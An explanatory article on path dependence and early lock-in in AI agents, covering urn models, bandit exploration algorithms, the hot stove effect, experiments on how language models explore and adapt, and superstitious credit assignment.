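# Path dependence and early lock-in of learned heuristics in long-running AI agents

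## What it means for an agent's past to lock in its behaviour

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and receives their results. Some agents now work for weeks at the same kind of task, and events in the first days can shape what an agent does much later, sometimes only because they happened first. Economists call this path dependence and have debated its role in the history of typewriters and railways. An agent usually gets locked into a heuristic, a learned rule of thumb that it follows without checking it again.

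Suppose an assistant copies the figures from a supplier's invoices into a spreadsheet every morning. It has two tools for reading the invoices. Tool A gets the figures right on 80 days out of 100 and tool B on 95, but nobody has told the assistant this. On the first morning, the assistant tries B, but B's server happens to be down for maintenance, so it switches to A, which works. On the fiftieth morning, it still uses A. Did the first morning cause this, and if so, why didn't the other 49 undo it?

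An agent's policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that it uses to choose its next action. Here the policy picks A or B. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a correct spreadsheet and 0 for a wrong one. The assistant counts as learning if past rewards and observations change its policy.

### Where an agent keeps its experience

A bad first morning can matter on the fiftieth only if some trace of it survives. There are three places where it might.

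A neural network's weights are the numbers that training changes. If a developer trains the assistant's model on a record of its own work, the record of its first morning may change the weights slightly, but nobody can identify that change by inspecting the network. The weights don't change between rounds of training, however many mornings the assistant works.

The context is the text a language model receives as input when it produces its next output. Each call to the model starts from scratch, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so the model can draw only on its weights and the context. An agent that works for several days accumulates more observations, tool outputs and reasoning than the context can hold, so the earliest material eventually drops out.

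An agent can get around that limit with external memory, which consists of files or records that it writes and reads back later, outside its weights and its current context. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a longer context is no substitute because it doesn't provide storage that lasts between sessions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) counts durability as an advantage of external memory, since an external store can keep old information in its original form, while new training can overwrite what a network learned earlier. This durability helps when the information is right, but if the assistant mistakenly wrote "B is unreliable, use A" on the first morning, the store can preserve that mistake too.

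Experience also moves between these places. The assistant copies a line from its context into a file and reads the file back into its context the next day, and a developer may later train a new model on the whole record. Deleting the file after that would not remove what training had put into the new model's weights.

### Influence that fades and influence that lasts

An agent's behaviour is path dependent if it ends up depending on the order or accidents of its experience as well as on what there was to learn. In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) distinguishes two processes that people often confuse: those in which the past affects the next outcome, and those in which it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. If an assistant's first morning leads it to avoid one of two tools for a week, but it then goes back to trying both, that morning changed only a handful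 of choices. Almost every learning system shows this weaker kind of dependence on the past.

The strong sense is harder to establish than it looks. Page uses a standard theorem about processes that have a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other. Any such process settles into the same long-run distribution whatever happened first, so early events can matter permanently only if one of those conditions fails. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, by the economic historian Paul David (2000), uses the same property to define a path-dependent process as one that cannot escape its history.

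Lock-in goes further than path dependence. David uses the term for a system that has entered a region it cannot leave without some outside shock, whether that region is good, bad, or as good as any other. A narrower definition is more useful for agents: a behaviour is locked in when further ordinary experience no longer changes it, even though a better one is available. This excludes an assistant that settled early on the better tool and kept using it, since nothing is wrong with that behaviour.

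The narrower sense still covers two different situations. In the first, the assistant keeps using A because it never tries B again, so it never sees evidence against its habit. In the second, it has the evidence, a log full of A's errors and a few clean results from B, but uses A anyway. More trials of B would probably fix the first problem but would do little for the second, where something is stopping the evidence from having its normal effect.

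A primacy effect occurs when earlier items affect the outcome more than later items of equal value as evidence. It can occur without lock-in, since an early result may count double and still be outweighed by enough later ones. An agent can also become locked in to something it learned recently, without any primacy effect.

### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of a self-reinforcing process is an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Each step consists of drawing a ball at random, putting it back, and adding another of the same colour, and the steps repeat indefinitely. The mathematician George Pólya devised the scheme to model, among other things, the spread of disease.

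Suppose the first three draws are all red. This is not a rare start: its probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four. The urn now holds four reds and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 0.8. Less obviously, 0.8 is also the expected share of red in the distant future. A red draw would raise the share to 5/6 and a blue draw would lower it to 4/6, and the two possibilities balance exactly:

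0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8

At every later step, the expected next share of a colour in this urn also equals its present share. This makes the share a martingale, and *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the general result.

Each run settles at a fixed share of red, but that share varies between runs and need not be near the expected 0.8. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the exact distribution. When the urn holds only the original pair of balls, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Once it holds four reds and one blue, the final share x has density 4x³ (the Beta(4,1) distribution), so about a third of runs end above 90% red and one in sixteen ends with a blue majority. Early luck has shifted the odds a long way without deciding the result, even though red was never better than blue and there was nothing in the urn to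 learn.

Whether this is a primacy effect depends on whether one compares finished sequences or changes one draw and lets the later draws respond. The probability of a given sequence depends only on how many reds and blues it contains, and red-red-blue leaves the urn in the same state as blue-red-red. Page therefore does not call the urn path dependent, and keeps that term for processes in which order matters. But switching the first draw from blue to red raises the expected final share of red from 1/3 to 2/3, because all the later draws build on it, while switching the hundredth raises it by only about 0.01. Every entry in a finished record can thus count equally even though the first few had the most influence on the rest, which is one reason why reading an agent's log is a poor way to find out what its early experience did.

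Small changes to the rule produce very different results. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, the shares approach half and half regardless of the early draws. In another of Page's variants, which he calls a cascade, no balls are added, but once the same colour has come up three times in a row, the other colour is permanently removed. If the first three draws are red, every later draw is also red, whereas in Pólya's urn the expected share of red would be 80%.

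In a third variant, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. Pemantle reports a theorem that the two colours' shares still converge to one half, because the single ball of the other colour eventually undoes the reinforcement. Convergence is extremely slow, however. The typical gap from one half shrinks in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power −2/1001, so halving it takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. Although this urn never locks in mathematically, anyone watching it for a human lifetime would say that it had, and this practical result matters more for agents that have to be useful this year.

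David and the economist Brian Arthur applied such ideas to technologies. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a market in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next buyer, so a chance lead can grow until even buyers who would have preferred the rival choose the leader. David's best-known case, the QWERTY keyboard, remains disputed. According to Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, the critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis cite studies giving the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of two to six per cent at most. For agents too, persistence alone does not establish lock-in, which also requires evidence that the neglected option was better by enough to justify switching.

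### What averaging does with an early result

The invoice assistant differs from the urn in one important way: B really is the better tool, and a sensible method of learning ought to find that out. The plainest method keeps one number for each tool, Q, as an estimate of its average reward. After each use of the tool it moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

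Here r is the reward just received, r − Q is the error in the estimate Q, and α, the step size, is the fraction of that error to correct.

If α is 1/n at the nth use of the tool, Q is the ordinary average. The first result replaces whatever guess Q started from, the second moves Q halfway to the new result, the third moves it a third of the way, and so on. After 50 uses, each outcome has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. (Weight here means a share in an average. It has nothing to do with the weights of a network.)

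If α stays at 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.1 × 0.9, the one before that 0.1 × 0.9², and the first of 50 about 0.0006 (0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹). The last ten outcomes carry 65% of the total weight. Recent outcomes count for more by design, because tools change. If somebody repairs B next month, its results from before the repair will be misleading.

If B fails on its first use but works on the next 49, the early failure has almost no effect on its estimated success rate. The estimate is 0.98 with an ordinary average, and 0.997 with a constant step of 0.1 and a starting guess of 0.5.

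An update can favour early outcomes if its step size shrinks faster, as 1/n². The first outcome then has a weight of 0.51 after 50 uses, and its weight never falls below one half. The table compares the three choices.

| Weight after 50 uses | α = 1/n | α = 0.1 | α = 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1st outcome | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.51 |
| 25th outcome | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.0016 |
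| 50th outcome | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

The influence of the starting point fades away completely only if the sum of the step sizes grows without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does so, slowly, but 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never gets past about 1.64, so later experience can make only a limited correction. Few people would use the second schedule to choose between two invoice readers, but it shows what a built-in primacy effect looks like, and that the two usual step sizes don't have one.

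A plain averaging rule either gives recent results more weight or weights all results equally, so if an agent's first experiences outweigh its later ones, another mechanism must be involved. One candidate appears in the example, where the formula updates B's estimate only on mornings when the assistant uses B, so an agent that drops an option after a bad start learns nothing more about it. The agent may also credit an action with a result that was due to chance. Inside a network, early training data can leave the weights less able to learn from later data, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can narrow a policy to one behaviour before the alternatives have been tried enough. Other candidates require no change in the weights. Text near the start of a context can influence what the model writes later, the agent can reread a note in external memory each morning and treat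 it as established fact, or it can build so much work on its first plan that it never reconsiders that plan.

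## How an early bad result can end the search for a better option

When the invoice assistant stopped using tool B after a server fault, it also lost its only source of information about B. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown odds. At each step, the agent picks one option, or arm, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. It doesn't learn what reward the other arms would have given. It tries to maximize its total reward over the whole run.

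The agent exploits when it picks the arm that looks best on the results so far, and explores when it picks another arm to learn more about it. Exploring usually lowers reward now and helps only if it leads to better choices later. Regret is the total reward the agent loses through its choices, calculated as the average reward from always using the best arm minus the average reward from the arms it actually used.

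### One trial each

A greedy agent always takes the option that looks best so far and never tries one just to learn about it. For example, it might have two new tools, one that succeeds on 80% of uses and one that succeeds on 60%. It tries each once, then always uses whichever has the higher average success rate so far.

The better tool fails its trial with probability 0.2, and the worse one succeeds with probability 0.6, so both happen in 12% of runs (0.2 × 0.6). In those runs the better tool has an average of 0. The worse tool has one success, so its average after n uses is at least 1/n, which stays above 0 however many times it fails afterward. The agent therefore never tries the better tool again.

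Running the agent for longer doesn't help. Its estimate for the worse tool settles near the correct value of 0.6, but its estimate for the better tool is wrong, and only using that tool again could correct it. The agent loses about 200 successes in 1,000 uses and about 2,000 in 10,000, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

The true risk is higher than 12%, because the agent can also abandon the better tool for good after a later failure. Suppose both tools succeed at first, and the agent then happens to pick the better one and sees it fail. The better tool's average falls to 1/2, so the agent switches to the worse tool, whose average is 1. If the agent keeps its current tool when the averages tie, it will return only once the worse tool's failures outnumber its successes. The worse tool succeeds 60% of the time and starts one success ahead, so the probability that the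 agent ever returns is (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44, and in the other 56% of such cases it never does.

### The hot stove effect

Greedy choice is an extreme case of a more general asymmetry in how agents correct their estimates. If an agent overestimates an option, it keeps using it and the new results bring the estimate down, but it avoids an option it underestimates, so that estimate stays too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They argued that the effect could make people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty even if they dislike neither.

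An agent can come to underestimate an option by sampling it less after a bad start, without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, where payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all a learner's samples is then −0.141 in expectation instead of 0, and 58.7% of learners have a negative average.

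These learners calculate their averages correctly. If the first two samples average +1, the learner takes ten more, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner takes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. Bad starts affect the final average more than good ones because fewer samples follow them, even though they are no more common here.

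Denrell proved that the same bias appears for any distribution of payoffs, as long as better early results lead to larger later samples. It also affects learners who give recent results more weight, so the constant step size that made the influence of the assistant's first morning fade would not remove it. Bayesian learners, who start from accurate prior probabilities and update them correctly, are right on average, but most still end up too pessimistic. In a version of the example with noisier payoffs, 57.7% did. The pessimists hold mild beliefs based on few samples, and a smaller number of optimists hold stronger beliefs that balance them out. An agent can therefore reason perfectly about its evidence and still be likely to undervalue an option.

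The bias disappears if the learner fixes the number of samples in advance, because early results then don't affect how much evidence it collects. It should also disappear if the agent can see the results of options it didn't take. An investor who sells a share can still look up its price every day, and the invoice assistant could run both tools on every invoice and compare them. Even when early results affect the sample size, the bias shrinks as samples accumulate, but the greedy agent doesn't keep sampling.

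Denrell and March pointed to another protection, which is to learn more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. An agent that learns this way gives up on good options less readily after a bad start, but it also stays longer with options that really are bad.

### Rules that return to a neglected option

The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time. An agent that follows the ε-greedy rule picks a tool at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best average result so far. With two tools and ε = 0.1, a neglected tool still gets 5% of the uses. The agent keeps using that tool at this rate long after it has enough evidence to stop.

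The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, directs its exploration towards the arms with the least evidence. In the standard version, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, the agent tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest score:

score = Q + √(2 ln t / n)

Q is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has used that arm, and t is the total number of uses across all arms. The square root is the exploration bonus. It shrinks each time the agent uses the arm and grows slowly while the agent uses others.

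The table follows the same unlucky start, in which the 80% tool fails once and the 60% tool succeeds once. It shows the case least favourable to the better tool, where the 60% tool keeps succeeding every time.

| Uses so far | Score of the 80% tool | Score of the 60% tool | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 60% tool |
| 4 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 1 + 0.96 = 1.96 | 60% tool |
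| 6 | 0 + 1.89 = 1.89 | 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 | 80% tool |

The agent returns to the better tool by the seventh use, or sooner if the 60% tool fails before then. A second failure would only postpone the next trial, because ln t grows without limit. For the same reason, the agent never stops trying the worse tool, but those trials become rare. This agent's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of uses, while the greedy agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of uses.

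Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, gets a similar result with randomness. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, draws a random value from each, and uses the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the agent explores less. If the agent began by treating every success rate as equally likely, it has a one in six chance of picking the better tool on the next use after the unlucky start.

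### When it makes sense to stick with an early choice

Exploration gives up likely successes now for information that may help later, and an agent with little time left may never make up the loss. Suppose an agent has one tool that it knows succeeds with probability p, and another that has failed on its only trial. If every success rate for the second tool seemed equally likely beforehand, its expected success rate is now 1/3. Trying it once more instead of using the first tool therefore means p − 1/3 fewer successes on average.

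At most, such a trial could reveal the second tool's exact success rate. Knowing that rate would add an average of (1 − p)³/3 successes per later use, since the agent would switch only if the second tool turned out to be better. If p is 0.6, the trial loses an average of 0.267 successes and gains at most 0.021 per later use, so the agent needs at least 13 later uses to make up the loss. That minimum rises to 175 if p is 0.8 and to 14,800 if p is 0.95.

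These are minimum figures, because a real trial reveals much less than the exact rate. They also leave out any harm from a failed trial beyond one lost success, and an invoice tool that corrupts the accounts could do far more harm than that. The figures depend heavily on the agent's initial beliefs. An assistant that knew B came from a supplier with a good record, or that B's server had been down for maintenance, would have much more reason to try it again.

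An agent can thus make a sensible decision with the information it has and still permanently abandon the better tool. Continuing to avoid that tool becomes a mistake when the agent will need such a tool many more times and could retest it with little effort.

### How language models explore

A language model agent doesn't apply UCB or Thompson sampling unless a developer builds them in. It usually reads a record in its context of earlier choices and their results, then produces its next choice as text. Whether it explores depends on its training and prompt.

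*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, the model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. The researchers used 32 basic prompt designs, which varied the wording of the task, the format of the history and whether the model could reason in writing before it answered.

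Total reward is noisy over 100 rounds, so the researchers also counted suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure from round t if the agent never picks the best arm from that round on. With t at the halfway point, UCB failed in 2% of runs, Thompson sampling in 1% and a greedy algorithm in 48%. GPT-4 with the most basic prompt failed in five of ten runs. In a longer test of 20 runs of 500 rounds each, it failed in more than 60% of runs.

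After 100 rounds, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB because the runs that happened to settle on the best button early did very well. Someone looking only at reward at that point would have missed the problem. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4 fell well behind UCB. It also was not simply greedy, since with the basic prompt it chose the button with the best average so far in only about half of the rounds.

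The only combination that worked reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning, and a summary that listed each button's average and number of uses. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds each, this version had suffix failures in 3% of runs. The figure rose to 12% when the researchers replaced the summary with the raw history. With some other prompts, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures but spread its choices almost evenly until the end, so it never used what it had learned.

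A model might settle on a bad arm because it can't work out the averages from a long list of results. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this separately from exploration by giving each model a finished history of five arms and asking which had the best record. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories and small differences between arms, but GPT-5-mini answered correctly every time. So when a model of that generation settles on a bad arm in a simple bandit, misreading the averages probably isn't the cause. Harris and Slivkins also found that language models are good at one form of exploration, which is suggesting a short list of promising actions when there are too many to try. A standard bandit algorithm can then choose among them.

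A small change in a prompt's wording can also affect how well a model explores. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, asked models from the GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 generation to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by finding out which arm that was. With the first wording, models often committed early to a worse arm. The second improved exploration considerably, and GPT-4 came close to the classical algorithms when two arms' success rates differed by at least 40 percentage points. It still struggled when the difference was 20 points, as it is between the 80% and 60% tools.

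A tool's name can bias a model against it before the first trial. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the options in a bandit task labels that suggested how rewarding each would be. The models explored less, which improved their results when the labels were accurate and made them much worse when the labels were misleading. A tool called "legacy_reader" could therefore start at a disadvantage even if it had never failed.

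Agents also committed early in a more recent study, *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026). In each of 30 runs, they had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two other agents. In most runs, they settled on one within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the work, and it was often the worse one. The UCB algorithm tried both and then mostly used the better one.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a choice between two planets, X and Y, which each produced gold on 25% of visits. The models almost always started with X. At the least random output setting, each model made 80 or more of its 100 visits to the same planet in at least 90% of runs. After a visit that produced no gold, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

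The planets were equally good, so this habit did the models no harm and doesn't count as lock-in. In the other half of the experiment, one planet was better, and the models found it and stayed there. But the better planet was always X, where they tended to start, so the experiment couldn't show what they would have done after a lucky start on the worse planet.

### When the better option changes

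A reversal-learning task lets an agent form a preference, then makes that preference wrong. The same three researchers, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), gave such a task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. The models chose between two planets for 250 trials. At any time, the planets' chances of a win were 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. The odds changed once a model had picked the target planet in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. The researchers warned the models that the better planet might change several times.

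All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins, but they reacted differently to losses. The table gives the averages when the changes came in random order and includes a human reference group.

| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old planet after a reversal | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
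| Humans | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

Switching rarely after a loss can be reasonable, because the better planet still loses one time in five and an agent that left it after every loss would waste many trials. Gemini-3-Flash won almost as often as the humans while switching less than half as often. DeepSeek-V3.2 was more clearly rigid. Its average streak on the old planet was longer than the longest period between changes in the odds, so it often stayed there through the next change as well.

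The greedy agent got stuck because it received no evidence about the better tool, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 barely reacted to plenty of evidence that its preferred planet had stopped giving rewards. When Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to DeepSeek-V3.2's choices, the estimated step size after a loss was only about 0.03. Gemini-3-Flash's was about 0.26, and its persistence seemed to come more from how consistently it chose the option with the higher estimated value, even when the difference was small.

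The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, and models have behaved more flexibly in other tasks. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct responses changed without warning and accuracy fell to almost zero. In sessions where models and humans had inferred the structure of the task, a single error was enough for models to recover to about 80% on the next trial and humans to over 90%. An error in that task was far more informative than one loss on a planet that gives a reward 80% of the time. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all but one of the models tested beat humans at adapting to changed rules. Most of those models' errors still came from persisting with an old choice, while humans made more errors of other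 kinds.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) moved the test closer to real agent work. Four models handled scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at any time, and which one worked changed without notice during a 90-turn run. Ye also restarted each run from saved points with and without a change, to separate the effect of the change from the model's usual error rate.

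The hardest change was to a group that had never worked before, which an agent had good reason to rule out. GPT-5.5, a frontier model at the time, completed 87% of turns after such a change, compared with 98% when nothing had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94% to 66%, MiMo-V2.5 from 100% to 60%, and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite from 80% to 39%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to keep whichever group it had settled on early in the run, so some runs went well throughout and others failed throughout.

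GPT-5.5 succeeded largely by calling several groups in the same turn. This uses more calls, but it also shows the agent how the alternatives are doing, and the hot stove effect depends on the agent not having that information.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for staying with the group that worked rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5, from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. It barely changed for MiMo-V2.5.

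The instruction suited this test because a working tool never failed by chance. With the 80% and 60% tools, an agent that switched after every failure would use the better tool two thirds of the time and succeed on 73% of uses. That is more than the 60% it would get if stuck with the worse tool, but less than the 80% it could get if it knew which failures to ignore.

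## How chance outcomes become rules

An agent that keeps collecting results can still go wrong if it misjudges what caused them. Superstitious learning means repeating or avoiding an action because of an outcome it did not cause. The name comes from an experiment with pigeons, and psychologists have disputed how to explain the results for decades.

### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described feeding hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did. He kept each bird at 75% of its normal weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day, where a food hopper swung into reach for five seconds, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung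 their heads and bodies like pendulums.

Skinner explained these habits as a feedback loop. A bird becomes more likely to soon repeat whatever it was doing when food arrived, so the next feeding is more likely to coincide with that action and strengthen the habit further. Early luck reinforces itself, as in Pólya's urn, but the habit also weakens each time the bird performs the action without getting food. Skinner therefore expected short intervals between feedings to work best, and he found 15 seconds much more effective than a minute.

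One of Skinner's birds learned to hop from side to side. After he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit almost disappeared. The hopping returned when he restarted the timed feeding. He then stopped the food until the habit faded again, but this time, when feeding resumed, the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping. Skinner attributed the new habit to a different chance pairing with food.

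*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) repeated Skinner's procedure but recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds that received free food mostly held their heads in the food opening, so food followed this behaviour more often than any other. They then abruptly stopped doing it, although by Skinner's reasoning it should have become their habit. All four birds ended up pecking the wall around the opening as feeding time approached. Turning and wing flapping came mainly just after a feeding, when no food was due, so accidental rewards could hardly explain them either.

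Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tried to establish particular habits in four pigeons before giving them free food. They rewarded two for pecking the wall and two for turning in circles, then gave all four free food every 15 seconds. The trained actions soon faded, and the birds began stepping, bumping and bobbing along the wall that held the hopper, as nearly all the untrained birds did. Other birds stopped this behaviour during 12 sessions without food but resumed it when the food returned, whereas Skinner's bird had eventually changed its habit. When the researchers moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, much as pigeons do when looking for scattered grain.

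Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out food-seeking behaviour typical of the species. But rewards still had some effect. When the researchers withheld food from birds that stood near the hopper wall, three of four gradually spent less time there.

Skinner stood by his account in *Upon Further Reflection* (excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation), writing that he had repeated the experiment many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that the form of each bird's ritual was unpredictable. But informal demonstrations are weak evidence against systematic records in which most of the birds behaved alike.

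If many copies of an AI agent have different luck but all develop the same odd habit, the cause is probably a tendency they started with. For example, the language models that nearly always visited planet X first had no results to learn from when they made that choice.

### Crediting the wrong action

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a result. An agent observes the order of events but not their causes. When it knows nothing else about its environment, a common rule is to credit actions "according to how recently they were made", as the computer scientist Richard Sutton put it (quoted in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, 2024).

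Sutton's algorithm TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference, is the standard example. When a result is better than the agent expected, the algorithm raises its estimates for the actions that came before it, by an amount that shrinks with every step back in time:

change for an action k steps back = α × δ × (γλ)ᵏ

Here δ is the difference between the result and the expectation, α is the step size, and γλ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly credit fades.

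Suppose the invoice assistant chooses tool B, checks the totals, renames the file and posts a greeting in the team's chat. A reward for the correct spreadsheet arrives immediately afterwards. If γλ is 0.8, the greeting gets full credit, renaming the file gets 0.8 of it, checking the totals 0.64, and the choice of B 0.51. Yet the choice of B may have made the spreadsheet correct, and the greeting had no effect on it.

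*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a general problem in which an action close in time to a result gets high credit whether or not it caused the result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) still calls time a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but one that learning can improve on. According to *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic*, credit that fades with time also has a statistical advantage, because it can cover a longer stretch of past actions without increasing the worst-case bias or variance of the estimate.

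Experience can correct the error if the agent varies what it does. On mornings when the assistant skips the greeting, the reward still arrives, and the estimates adjust. If the assistant posts the greeting every morning, it never gets that comparison. The hot stove effect can also begin when an agent wrongly blames an action for a failure.

Even a complete log may not show which action deserves the credit. Zhang (2026) proves this in *From Reasoning to Agentic* with a small abstract example that also fits the invoice assistant. Suppose invoices come in two equally common formats, which the log doesn't record. The assistant happens to use A for every invoice in one format and B for every invoice in the other, and all the spreadsheets are correct. A might be able to read both formats and B only one, or the reverse. The log would be identical in both cases, but A's success rate across all invoices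 would be 50 percentage points higher than B's in the first case and 50 points lower in the second. Someone would have to run both tools on the same invoice to find out which case is true.

### A game-playing agent that ran to a corner

In an early example from deep reinforcement learning, *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained to play Invest, a small game in which the player collects coins and can hand some of them to three bankers, who each pay back more after a delay. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red banker turns 7 points into 15 after 60 steps, and the blue banker turns 5 points into 10 after 90 steps. An investment therefore looks like a loss at first, and the agent has to connect it with a gain that comes much later.

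The agents soon learned to avoid the blue and red bankers. In all five training runs, the agent ended up with the same routine of investing with the green banker, running to a far corner of the board, waiting there for the payout and running back to invest again. It would have earned more by standing next to the banker. The agents averaged about 70 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game's next steps, averaged 190.

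Bontrager and colleagues suggested that an agent had wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when the payout came, and learned to go there each time. They compared this behaviour to that of Skinner's pigeons. But all five agents learned nearly the same routine, as pigeons did in later experiments, and the agents differed mainly in whether they ran to the top or the bottom corner. The run took about as long as the banker's delay, so it may also have helped the agents predict when the payout would come. Changing the delay or the board size would have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers kept both fixed.

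### Lessons written after one unlucky run

Many language model agents learn from results by writing a lesson after a run, saving it in external memory and reading it before later runs. ReasoningBank, a memory system from 2025, uses separate instructions for writing lessons after successes and after failures. The failure instruction tells the model to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then to write up to three items that would help prevent the failure, preferably as "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". This wording implies that the agent did something wrong, but a good choice can also fail by chance.

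*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 invented situations, or worlds, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices or exporting data, and two tools that could do it. A log showed each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%, and both cost the same. In a sample world, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the other in 145 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the first tool's rate only to 83.8%.

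For each world, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent chose either the better or the worse tool, then assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki fixed and published the design and analysis plan before the main experiment, so the main result does not depend on choices made after seeing the data.

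The memory item could be a matched lesson, which the model had written from the result the reader saw, or a swapped lesson, which it had written from the opposite result. For comparison, other readers received an irrelevant fact or a bare order to use the worse tool. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool, averaged over the models.

| Previous run | Matched lesson | Swapped lesson | Irrelevant fact | Bare order |
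|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

After a chance failure of the better tool, readers with an irrelevant fact almost always stayed with that tool, so the report of the failure alone did little harm. With the lesson written from the failure, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The main measure also subtracts the small differences that appeared without a lesson:

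(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The lesson alone was not enough to make readers choose the worse tool either. They chose it only 0.2% of the time when they saw a lesson written from a failure next to a report that the better tool had just succeeded. The experiment had no memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

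A matched lesson added no evidence about the tools beyond what the reader already had in the log and the report of the previous run. But the reader was told only that its memory items came from earlier runs, so it could have assumed that the lesson drew on wider experience.

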